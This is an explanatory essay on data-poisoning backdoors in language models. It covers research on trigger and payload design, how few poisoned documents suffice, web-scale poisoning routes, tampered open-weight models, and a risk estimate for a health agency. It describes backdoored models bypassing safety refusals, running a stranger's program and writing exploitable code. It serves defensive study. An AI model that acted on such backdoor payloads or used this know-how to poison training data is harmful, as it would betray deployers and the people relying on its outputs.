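# Backdoors from poisoned training data in sensitive AI systems, and what resilient designs would need to provide

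## What a poisoned-data backdoor is and why ordinary testing misses it

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds or alters training data to change what the model learns. Researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers since 2017, and later on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. The usual way to test a model is to run it on many inputs and score the results. This works tolerably well for most faults but badly for backdoors, because of how developers build these models and because of some simple arithmetic.

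### How a language model is built, and who supplies the data

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software feeds the model long stretches of text and has it predict each next token. The software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This procedure does not distinguish honest documents from dishonest ones, so the model tends to learn whatever patterns recur in the text.

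Nobody can read all the text used to train a large language model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers therefore scrape a wide range of sources, mostly on the public web. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that these include personal websites and blog posts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can therefore write something that ends up in a model's training data.

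A newly pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training. In the recipe Vassilev and colleagues describe, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Next, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the second model would score highly. Some developers skip the second model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Safety training uses the same methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

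Post-training datasets are far smaller than the web, and developers curate them more closely, but outsiders still write much of their content. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that external contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an adversary could become one of them. They add that researchers know less about how practical this route is than about the web route. The comparisons used in safety training are open to attack too. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, an attacker who poisons them can give the model a word that works like a master password for requests it would otherwise refuse. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that safety training deactivates backdoors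 from the fine-tuning stage but does not eliminate them.

The organisation that deploys a model often starts with another company's model, fine-tunes it on its own records, and inherits whatever the first developer's data put there.

### Trigger and payload

One harmless experiment by Souly and colleagues illustrates these terms. They took a version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and trained it further on a mixture of clean and poisoned samples. Each poisoned sample began as normal text, followed by an invented three-word phrase that sounded like Latin, and then continued in German. The resulting model continued English text in English unless the phrase appeared, in which case it switched to German.

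The phrase is the trigger, meaning the word, pattern or context that sets off a backdoor. The switch to German is the payload, which is what the model does once the trigger appears. The backdoor is the learned connection between the two. Souly and colleagues picked this payload because anyone can check which language a text is in, and because being more capable does not by itself make a model score better on it.

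The model still writes English when the phrase is absent because next-token training penalises wrong predictions, and German is a wrong prediction almost everywhere in the data except after the phrase. A model that switched at random would be penalised on millions of clean documents, so the rule that best fits the data is to switch only after the phrase. As a result, hiding the backdoor takes the attacker little or no extra work.

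Other payloads follow the same pattern. In a companion experiment, the same group used as few as 250 poisoned documents to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then post-trained them on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The resulting agents would download and run a stranger's program when the trigger appeared.

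The idea comes from image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who outsources training to a dishonest supplier and accepts the classifier if it reaches an agreed accuracy on a private test set. Acting as the supplier, they added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs, to the training set. The resulting classifier classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the sticker, its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for one without the backdoor, so the customer would have had little reason to reject it. With a picture of a bomb as the sticker, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately would probably have noticed.

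### Three problems that look similar

People often confuse backdoors with prompt injection. In a prompt injection, malicious text reaches the model during use, for instance inside a web page that an assistant is summarising, and the model follows it as though its operator had written it. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and it can work on an unpoisoned model. A backdoor is already in the parameters when the model is deployed. An attacker may combine the two by using a web page or a support ticket to deliver the trigger. Hu and colleagues simulated this by placing one of their triggers in ticket excerpts, chat messages and log files. Models trained without the poisoned data never produced the payload when shown the same material, so the text alone was not enough to cause it. The same comparison would distinguish a backdoor from prompt injection in most real cases, but few deployers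 have the unpoisoned version of the suspect model that it requires.

An older form of poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues describe early attacks on spam filters in which the attacker's messages contained long runs of words typical of legitimate mail, until the filter began to block legitimate mail too. This damage usually shows up in standard performance figures because it affects all kinds of inputs. A backdoor is designed not to affect those figures. Even the gibberish backdoor, which makes the model look broken to anyone who triggers it, leaves output coherent when the trigger is absent.

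Finally, an AI system is also a software system, with libraries, plugins and servers that an intruder can tamper with. Someone who swaps the model file or edits the code around it can produce behaviour that a user could not tell from a backdoor. A cryptographic checksum (a short fingerprint computed from a file) reveals a swapped file but not a backdoor learned from data, because in that case the file is exactly the one the developer made. In an intermediate case, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters or the training process directly, or publishes a rigged model for others to build on. This can produce the same sort of backdoor, and securing the training data would not prevent it.

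### What experimenters measure

Most experiments on backdoors report some version of three numbers. Souly and colleagues define them for the language switch as follows.

- Attack success rate is the share of outputs with the trigger present in which the model switches to German.
- Clean accuracy is the share of outputs without the trigger in which it does not switch.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of outputs in which it does not switch although the input contains a phrase that resembles the trigger.

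An attacker wants all three at 100%. The last, near-trigger accuracy, is easy to overlook but matters a lot for detection. If a crude backdoor fires on anything vaguely Latin, a user who has never heard of the trigger will eventually set it off, while a precise one fires only on the trigger itself. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia at several points in its training, clean accuracy did not change. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, then quickly recovered to nearly 100% as they continued training on clean text. A backdoor planted early in training therefore has time to become precise before anyone tests the finished model.

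Results are not always comparable across studies. "Clean accuracy" in the sense above measures whether the payload stays hidden, but for an image classifier like the one in *BadNets* it means ordinary accuracy on unaltered pictures. Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the experimenter allows. Hu and colleagues give each prompt 32 attempts and count a success if the payload appears at least once, reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. By that standard, the attack success rate on their largest model was 92.7% with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. The rates for a single attempt can only be the same or lower.

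Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models, are no better at revealing a backdoor. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model and the original on eight benchmarks, and the scores differed by at most one percentage point, on a logic test called LogiQA. Their LogiQA score for the unpoisoned model differed from its published score by 1.5 points, more than the gap between the poisoned and original models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

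### Why more test prompts do not help much

A natural response is to test more. Suppose a tester knows nothing about the trigger and feeds the model random text, hoping to hit it by luck. The trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are then 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token sequences, and only one of them is the trigger. A million test prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain about 10⁹ positions at which a three-token sequence can start. The expected number of hits is

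10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. To expect a single hit, the tester would need a trillion prompts.

The chance of finding a trigger by testing depends almost entirely on the trigger's length. The same million prompts would hit a one-token trigger about 10,000 times, but a two-token trigger only 0.1 times on average. Each further token takes the attacker no extra effort and divides the tester's chances by 100,000, so no plausible amount of testing can compensate for a longer trigger.

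Real triggers and tests are not random, so one in a million is not the probability that a real test finds a real backdoor. The lack of randomness helps the tester in some ways. Test prompts consist of real language, where a trigger made of common words appears far more often than it would by chance. Some backdoors also respond to a whole family of inputs. The stronger of the two triggers that Hu and colleagues used was any file path containing a certain company's name, and it worked on paths that never occurred in the poisoned documents. A tester who happened to use any such path would have had a good chance of seeing the payload.

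On balance, however, testers who don't know the trigger lose more than they gain, because the attacker can choose it with the tests in mind. A string of odd characters that never occurs in ordinary prose will never occur in a test set made of ordinary prose, however large, so even the one-in-a-million figure is too generous in that case. Vassilev and colleagues define a trojan as a malicious modification hidden in a model until an attacker's signal sets it off. Their definition requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, because users would otherwise become suspicious. The attacker must still get a rare trigger to the model somehow, and the file-path trigger shows one way to do it. Paths with the company's name are scarce in general test sets but plentiful on that company's own machines, so the victim supplies the trigger during normal work.

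Other triggers are features such as sentence structure or writing style, which *GREAT* (2025), a study of backdoors in training on human feedback, lists alongside rare tokens and natural phrases. Souly and colleagues mention models that react to text about events after their deployment, which a test set written beforehand is unlikely to include. Counting token sequences gives no useful estimate of how likely tests are to find or miss triggers like these. That depends on whether the tests happen to include the kind of situation the attacker had in mind.

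Even a test that includes the trigger can miss the backdoor. The weaker trigger of Hu and colleagues, a string of rare characters, produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on only about a tenth of prompts, so a tester could type it in and see nothing wrong. Misbehavior can also go unnoticed when it does occur. If a trigger occurs in one test prompt out of 100,000, a million prompts will contain it ten times. If the model misbehaves all ten times, its overall score falls by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice in an average. A tester who checked individual outputs for forbidden actions might notice, provided that the payload was blatant, such as running an unknown program, rather than subtle, such as giving a slightly worse recommendation. This is the main reason researchers have tried to build detectors that do not depend on guessing the trigger.

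## How much an attack costs and what the experiments show

An attacker who poisons training data has to make the data and then get it into somebody's training set. An attacker who tampers with a finished model can skip the victim's training set, but has to persuade people to use that model. Most experiments measure only the work of making poisoned data, because researchers can study that without attacking anyone. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published what were then the largest experiments on poisoning during pretraining. They tested how many poisoned documents it takes to create a simple backdoor, and whether that number grows with the model's size.

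### Poisoned documents in pretraining

Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used 0.1%. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison, because the attacker's work grows with the data. The 2024 experiment could not show whether an attacker does need a fixed percentage, because Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same number of documents.

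To separate the two, Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's data, which gave 12 combinations. They added 12 more by training the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They ran all 24 with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

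Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger, and then random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part in the study, says gibberish was chosen because it can be measured in a model straight after pretraining, whereas a payload such as insecure code shows up reliably only after fine-tuning.

The measure was perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is. If the successive tokens of a text have probabilities p₁ to p_N under a language model, then

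perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)).

A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for coherent prose and very high for random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since text is noticeably degraded at about that point.

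The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where the rise in perplexity was above 200 at the end of training. The 250 documents total about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. The table shows what share of each model's data they made up. Its last two columns are approximate readings from Anthropic's published curves.

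| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Point in training at which the backdoor appeared | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the attack does not weaken. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. With 500 documents, most of these differences disappeared. The backdoor appeared at about the same stage in all four model sizes, and the final rise was between about 355 and 460.

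The curves also show that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models started to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after between 150 and 250. The attack with 100 documents therefore failed on the larger models by a narrow margin, and it would be a mistake to treat 100 as a safe level.

The language-switching experiments on Pythia, described in the previous section, had the same result in a different setting. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched to German about equally often at every rate. They also took versions of Pythia from three points in its original pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (a batch is the group of samples processed before each adjustment of the parameters), and trained each on wholly poisoned batches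 with the same settings. All three had a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches, although the last had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

Clean data does little to dilute the poison. Almost none of the clean documents contain the trigger, so the model learns very little from them about what to do when it appears.

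A rough calculation makes this more precise. Suppose a training set has N documents, of which P are poisoned, and the software goes through it once in batches of B documents. It then makes N/B updates to the parameters. Each update averages over its batch, so on average the poisoned documents contribute a fraction P/N of it. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and let g be how far a typical poisoned document pushes the parameters towards the backdoor. The total push over the whole of training is

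(N/B) × η × (P/N) × g = ηPg/B.

The dataset size, N, cancels out because adding clean data makes the poison a smaller part of each update but proportionally increases the number of updates.

This formula is only a first approximation that treats clean documents as neutral, ignores forgetting, and assumes that g stays the same as the model learns. It also implies that a lower learning rate should require more poison, which is roughly right. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo and cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, far less than the sixteenfold increase the formula gives.

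The argument does not apply to poison meant to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the effect of such poison grows with its share of the data.

Souly and colleagues point out that, dilution aside, larger models are probably easier to poison than smaller ones, because they tend to need fewer examples to learn something.

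One of their results does not fit the simple calculation, which implies that how the poison is distributed over batches should not matter. In the Pythia experiments, they varied the share of poisoned samples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often they inserted such a batch (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The attack needed more poisoned samples when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them, but the spacing of the batches hardly mattered.

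They hypothesize that a model must take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. A gradient step is one update of the parameters, computed from one batch. Five hundred poisoned samples produce one step if they are all in the same batch, but fifty if they are spread over fifty batches, with each step starting from the parameters the last one left. They leave testing this directly to future work. Batching probably matters little for attacks through the web, because a few hundred poisoned documents scattered among many millions would rarely share a batch.

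### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison on models that had already been safety-trained. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained the trigger and had compliant answers. The resulting model refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples needed for a given success rate barely changed.

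They also looked for a formula that fits these results. With n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned samples, it is

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for β gives about 30 poisoned samples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so a dataset 100 times larger requires about four more poisoned samples. The general pattern is more reliable than the precise numbers. The group warns that many other functions would fit about as well. Its formula for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 samples, but the actual runs, which again used a switch to German as the payload, needed between 50 and 90.

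The researchers could train GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, only through OpenAI's paid public fine-tuning service. They again varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and got similar results, though they could afford only one run for most settings at the largest size. Making the model comply with harmful requests took more poisoned samples than it did with Llama. The researchers cannot explain why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

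*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), a study from the company hydrox.ai, partly supports the finding. The researchers added a one-word trigger to some harmful requests and paired each with the one-word answer "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. Above about 50 such examples, the models nearly always began their answers with "Sure" when a request contained the trigger. This threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

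After writing "Sure", the Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, in up to about 80% of cases, while GPT-3.5 mostly stopped there. The backdoor was also less specific to its trigger than the one in Souly and colleagues' experiments. On average, the models gave harmful answers five times as often with the trigger as without it, so they must sometimes have complied when it was absent. The range of dataset sizes was also narrow. With 50 poisoned examples, the poisoning rate was between 0.5% and 5%, far above the rates in the models that Souly and colleagues pretrained from scratch.

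### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data sometimes makes an attack work better, so the number of poisoned examples is not all that matters. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and fine-tuning the original model on them had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the test questions that mentioned Michael and none of the control questions that did not.

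This form of poisoning is unusual because the training examples do not show the payload. But the same thing happened with an ordinary image classifier trained on handwritten digits. The poisoned pictures were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, mislabelled as 7. With 500 of them in the training data, the classifier mistook other patched digits for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch.

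Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression as a possible explanation. Suppose the regression predicts German output from a weight for the task (continuing a list of numbers) plus a weight for the trigger (the name Michael). The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so only the sum of the two weights matters, and training tends to put the weight on the task. The test questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the model doesn't answer in German. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or any link to German, which pushes the task's weight towards zero and leaves the trigger's weight to account for all the German output.

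So the share of poisoned examples can matter after all, but diluting them with clean ones can strengthen the backdoor. In a training set of fixed size, the German backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and absent when all of them were. An attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, fine-tuning on obsolete bird names made the model Gemma-3-4b-it write like a nineteenth-century author when the trigger appeared. It did so in 77.3% of answers after training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, but in only 7.7% when a set of the same size contained 100 poisoned examples.

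The clean data has to resemble the poison for this to work; using unrelated instructions weakened the effect. This affects how to read the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, who always matched the number of harmful requests answered with the trigger to the number refused without it. The refusals provide the contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe. A real developer's safety data would usually provide it too, so the design is realistic, but the reported poison counts may not hold for a dataset that lacks such examples.

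### How far the count result reaches

The figure of 250 documents is the most quoted result in this field, often without its conditions. It comes from experiments on models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 260 billion tokens. The 520-billion-parameter model mentioned in the previous section would need 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times as many as the largest of these, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of that dataset. There is no sign that the trend would break down before that scale, and the argument about cancelling dataset sizes gives some reason to expect it to continue, but Anthropic says it is unclear how far it will hold.

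The experiments also covered only a narrow range of training data, about 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. Many developers train small models on far more data per parameter, because the extra training improves the model without raising the cost of running it.

The payloads were simple. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and a model can switch to German if its training data included enough German text. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training. Souly and colleagues got models to bypass safety training, but only by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which developers curate more closely. Hu and colleagues showed with command-line agents that poisoned pretraining text can produce a more dangerous payload in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex payloads require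 more poisoned samples.

The group also did not put its pretraining backdoors through realistic safety training. It ran a small simulation in which 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened a backdoor fine-tuned into GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 almost entirely removed one from Pythia. The researchers placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, and they say they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish.

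I therefore read the result as strong evidence against the claim that big models are safe because the attacker's share of the data is tiny. It is much weaker evidence about how likely an attack on a commercial model is to succeed.

### Making the poison

Anthropic calls writing 250 malicious documents trivial compared with writing millions, and this is hard to dispute when each one consists of a borrowed paragraph and some noise. Subtler attacks, such as making a model recommend a flawed piece of software, require better documents. Each has to read like something a person might have written, and all of them have to train the model toward the same behavior. One person with a language model could still produce a few hundred of these.

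Testing whether the poison works is more expensive. The attacker usually doesn't know the victim's learning rate, batch size or data mixture, all of which affect the number of samples needed. The attacker can train a smaller model on the poison, but Clarke and colleagues warn that testing poisoned examples without clean data can substantially underestimate their effect. Using the wrong clean data could lead to an overestimate or an underestimate. An attacker who cannot test the poison can make extra documents as a precaution, but this makes the attack easier to notice.

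### Getting it into the training data

According to Anthropic, attackers' main difficulty has always been getting poisoned data into the training set, not producing enough of it. For example, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could simply make the page longer. On this view, learning that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor doesn't help an attacker much.

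I think this is partly right. It is true of an attacker who controls a source that developers are certain to use. Most would-be attackers have no such source and can only publish material and hope it is included, so the number of documents required matters a great deal to them. If one page in 20 gets through a developer's crawling and filtering, an attacker has to publish about 5,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, which is a few weeks' work with some automation. Getting in the 155,000 that a share of 0.1% would require takes more than 3 million. The real odds of inclusion differ between developers, who rarely publish them. Near-identical pages also tend to pass or fail a filter together, so an attacker cannot count on the average.

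The classic study of this step is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Tan and colleagues cite two inexpensive methods from it, both of which exploit the timing of data collection. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, which each user downloads separately. In a split-view attack, the attacker changes what is at a listed address, so that later users download different content from what the list's compiler saw. Frontrunning targets sites such as Wikipedia, which people copy in periodic snapshots. An attacker who makes a malicious edit shortly before a snapshot can get it into the dataset even if a volunteer reverses the edit soon afterwards.

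Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues put this at about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public dataset for pretraining. This was alarming when researchers thought in percentages, because it exceeded the 0.1% of training data that Zhang and colleagues poisoned. The finding that 250 documents can be enough makes most of that capacity unnecessary. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% would be about 700 million tokens, roughly 1,700 times as many as the 250 documents contained, so an attacker could fail at nearly every attempted edit and still have enough.

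That comparison combines the results of two studies that nobody has tested together. The 6.5% is an upper estimate based on how people collected data in 2023. Carlini and colleagues studied whether malicious text could reach a dataset, while Souly and colleagues started with the text already there. Between those two points, a developer chooses sources and filters the text, and both steps can change from one model to the next.

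One contractor could supply enough poisoned examples to attack a model through its fine-tuning data, since 50 to 100 examples are a small part of a dataset of 10,000. But the attacker would first have to get hired, or publish a dataset that the developer chooses to use.

### Getting a tampered model adopted

Some attackers can download an open-weight model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and offer the result to others, without touching anyone else's training data. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software-security company Semgrep, built such a backdoor in 2026. According to Digital Trends, which cites a report in *The Register*, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model switch JavaScript conventions even when told not to. She then tried a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code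 with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

Paxton-Fear's ten examples are not directly comparable with the 250 documents, though people have set them side by side as if the attack now needed only one twenty-fifth as much poisoned data. She ran the fine-tuning herself, so she could decide what else went into the data, how fast the model learned and when to stop. Someone with that much control has no particular need to keep the number of examples small. Her demonstration is good evidence that whoever trains a model can tamper with it using few resources, but it does not show that ten examples would be enough in a dataset that somebody else assembles and trains on.

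Others have had similar results. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025, describes planting backdoors with fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. One backdoor made a model insert a malicious script into web pages, and another made a phishing detector classify any email from a certain domain as safe. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a July 2026 blog post from the security company AISLE, describes fine-tuning backdoors into five open-weight models of different designs. The models added the payload every time they were asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and behaved normally on every other task tested. People with an interest in security ran these demonstrations on models and tests they chose themselves, so it is unsurprising that a backdoor worked every time.

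None of the three shows that anybody would use the tampered model, and getting people to use it is the attacker's main difficulty. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to an article by Paxton-Fear's employer, makes this point. A malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new checksum, so it doesn't affect anyone who insists on the original developer's release. In the author's view, digital signatures and control over who may publish under which name solved this problem years ago.

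Verifying checksums is a reasonable defence for an organisation that uses only official releases. It helps less when a deployer prefers a version that a third party has adapted to medical notes or a particular programming language, because a matching checksum then proves only that the file is the one the third party uploaded. To exploit this, the attacker has to offer a model good enough to be worth choosing, under a name that people trust, which may take months of honest work or the theft of someone's account. Nobody in these demonstrations tried to estimate that cost, but it is probably far more than $100.

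A poisoned dataset offered for download falls between the two routes. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers about coding agents, discusses it together with poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters. An attacker who publishes a dataset also has to win somebody's trust, but the victim does the training and chooses the settings. For this kind of attack, the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed with GPT-3.5-turbo are a better guide than Paxton-Fear's ten.

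## Judging whether a sensitive deployment is at risk

The experiments with 250 documents measured how little poison a simple backdoor needs. A hospital or ministry that wants to use a model needs to know more than that, because making the poison is only the beginning of an attack. Serious harm follows only if five things happen:

1. Someone makes poisoned data that works, at a cost they can bear.
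2. The data gets into the training set of a model that people will use for sensitive work.
3. The backdoor survives any later training.
4. The trigger reaches the deployed model.
5. The payload does serious harm before anyone notices and stops it.

Suppose a health agency wants a model to sort incident reports from clinics by urgency. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 20,000 old case notes, each labelled with the right urgency. The agency's staff wrote 18,000 of the notes, and a contractor that runs some of the clinics supplied the other 2,000. One possible attacker is a stranger who publishes poisoned web pages, hoping the developer of the original model will train on them. Another is a contractor employee who wants reports about the contractor's clinics to look less urgent than they are.

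The probabilities in the table are invented too. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the attacker tries and all the steps above it have succeeded, so multiplying the numbers in a column gives the attacker's overall chance of success.

| Step | Stranger, expensive poison | Stranger, cheap poison | Contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes poison that works | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gets it into the training data | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
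| Backdoor survives | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Trigger reaches the model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Serious harm before discovery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All five | 0.009% | 0.027% | 15% |

If the poison takes less effort to produce, the stranger's chance of success triples, but only from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 3,700. Raising a step's probability from p to 1 multiplies the total by 1/p, so reducing the effort further would raise the stranger's chance by at most another 11%, even if the first step became certain. Guaranteed access to the training data would multiply it by 20. The contractor's employee nearly has that guarantee, and also knows that the clinics' names will appear in the reports.

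The table leaves out how many people would attempt an attack, so an estimate of the risk also has to consider motives. Cheap poisoning methods may attract more attackers. If a thousand strangers each had an independent 0.027% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.00027)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 24%. Their chances would not be independent, though, because crude pages tend to fail the same filters. For the employee, including the likelihood of an attempt lowers the estimate. If the chance that anyone at the contractor would attempt this is 1 in 500, the risk from that source is about 0.03%, roughly the same as from one determined stranger.

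### How well each step holds up

The evidence for the first step is good for simple payloads, such as changing an urgency label. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 examples to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo. That many would make up less than 5% of the contractor's notes, although a model that sorts reports might need more or fewer.

It is much less certain that an outsider can get poisoned data into the training set. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a threat assessment from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls poisoning through the web a "spray and pray" operation because attackers control neither the filtering nor what the model learns from their text.

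Banerjee and Aarne also calculate how a filter would affect an attack that needs 250 poisoned documents. If the filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker would have to supply 250,000 documents. They find this worrying, because even that many would make up only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a very large model. But a filter that good, if one existed, would be a serious obstacle to a lone attacker, though probably not to an intelligence service.

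Post-training data is harder for outsiders to reach. Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning it usually takes an insider, although users can influence some models through the ratings they give to answers. They suspect that developers check this data less strictly than web text because they underestimate the threat from insiders. Souly and colleagues instead assume that developers curate it more closely. Developers publish too little about their checks to settle the question. In the health agency's case, the answer depends on whether anybody reads the contractor's 2,000 notes.

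Whether a backdoor survives depends on what training comes after it. A backdoor in the downloaded model has to last through the developer's safety training and then the agency's fine-tuning. The contractor's notes enter at the last stage, so a backdoor in them remains unless the agency takes deliberate steps to remove it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), points out that an attack with a 95% success rate in the laboratory can still fail in the field, because it may not persist through model updates or investigators may trace it to the attacker. Attackers also make mistakes. Khobare (2026), a software engineer, lists his own in the abstract of a conference talk: triggers that leaked, payloads that broke the model's functions, and merges of weights that ruined its performance on ordinary tasks.

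An outsider will find it hard to deliver the trigger unless it already occurs in the target's ordinary work. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a foreign intelligence service might do it after backdooring a coding model. The model could react to signs of American software, such as naming styles that only federal contractors use, or the service could have an insider at the target organisation slip a passphrase into the code. A backdoor requiring both triggers would stay dormant in the developer's tests. The passphrase is of limited use, though, because it requires an insider at every target, and an insider can often do damage without a backdoor.

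Whether anyone notices a backdoor in time depends on how the harm becomes visible. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 reports a day, 20 of which concern the contractor's clinics, and two of those are urgent. If the model marks both as routine, it mislabels about 60 urgent reports a month. An auditor who rereads 200 of that month's reports at random has about a 67% chance of seeing none of them. An injured patient's family might well complain before the auditor found anything. A software vulnerability harms nobody until someone exploits it, so it can go unnoticed for much longer.

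### Who might attack, and where it would matter most

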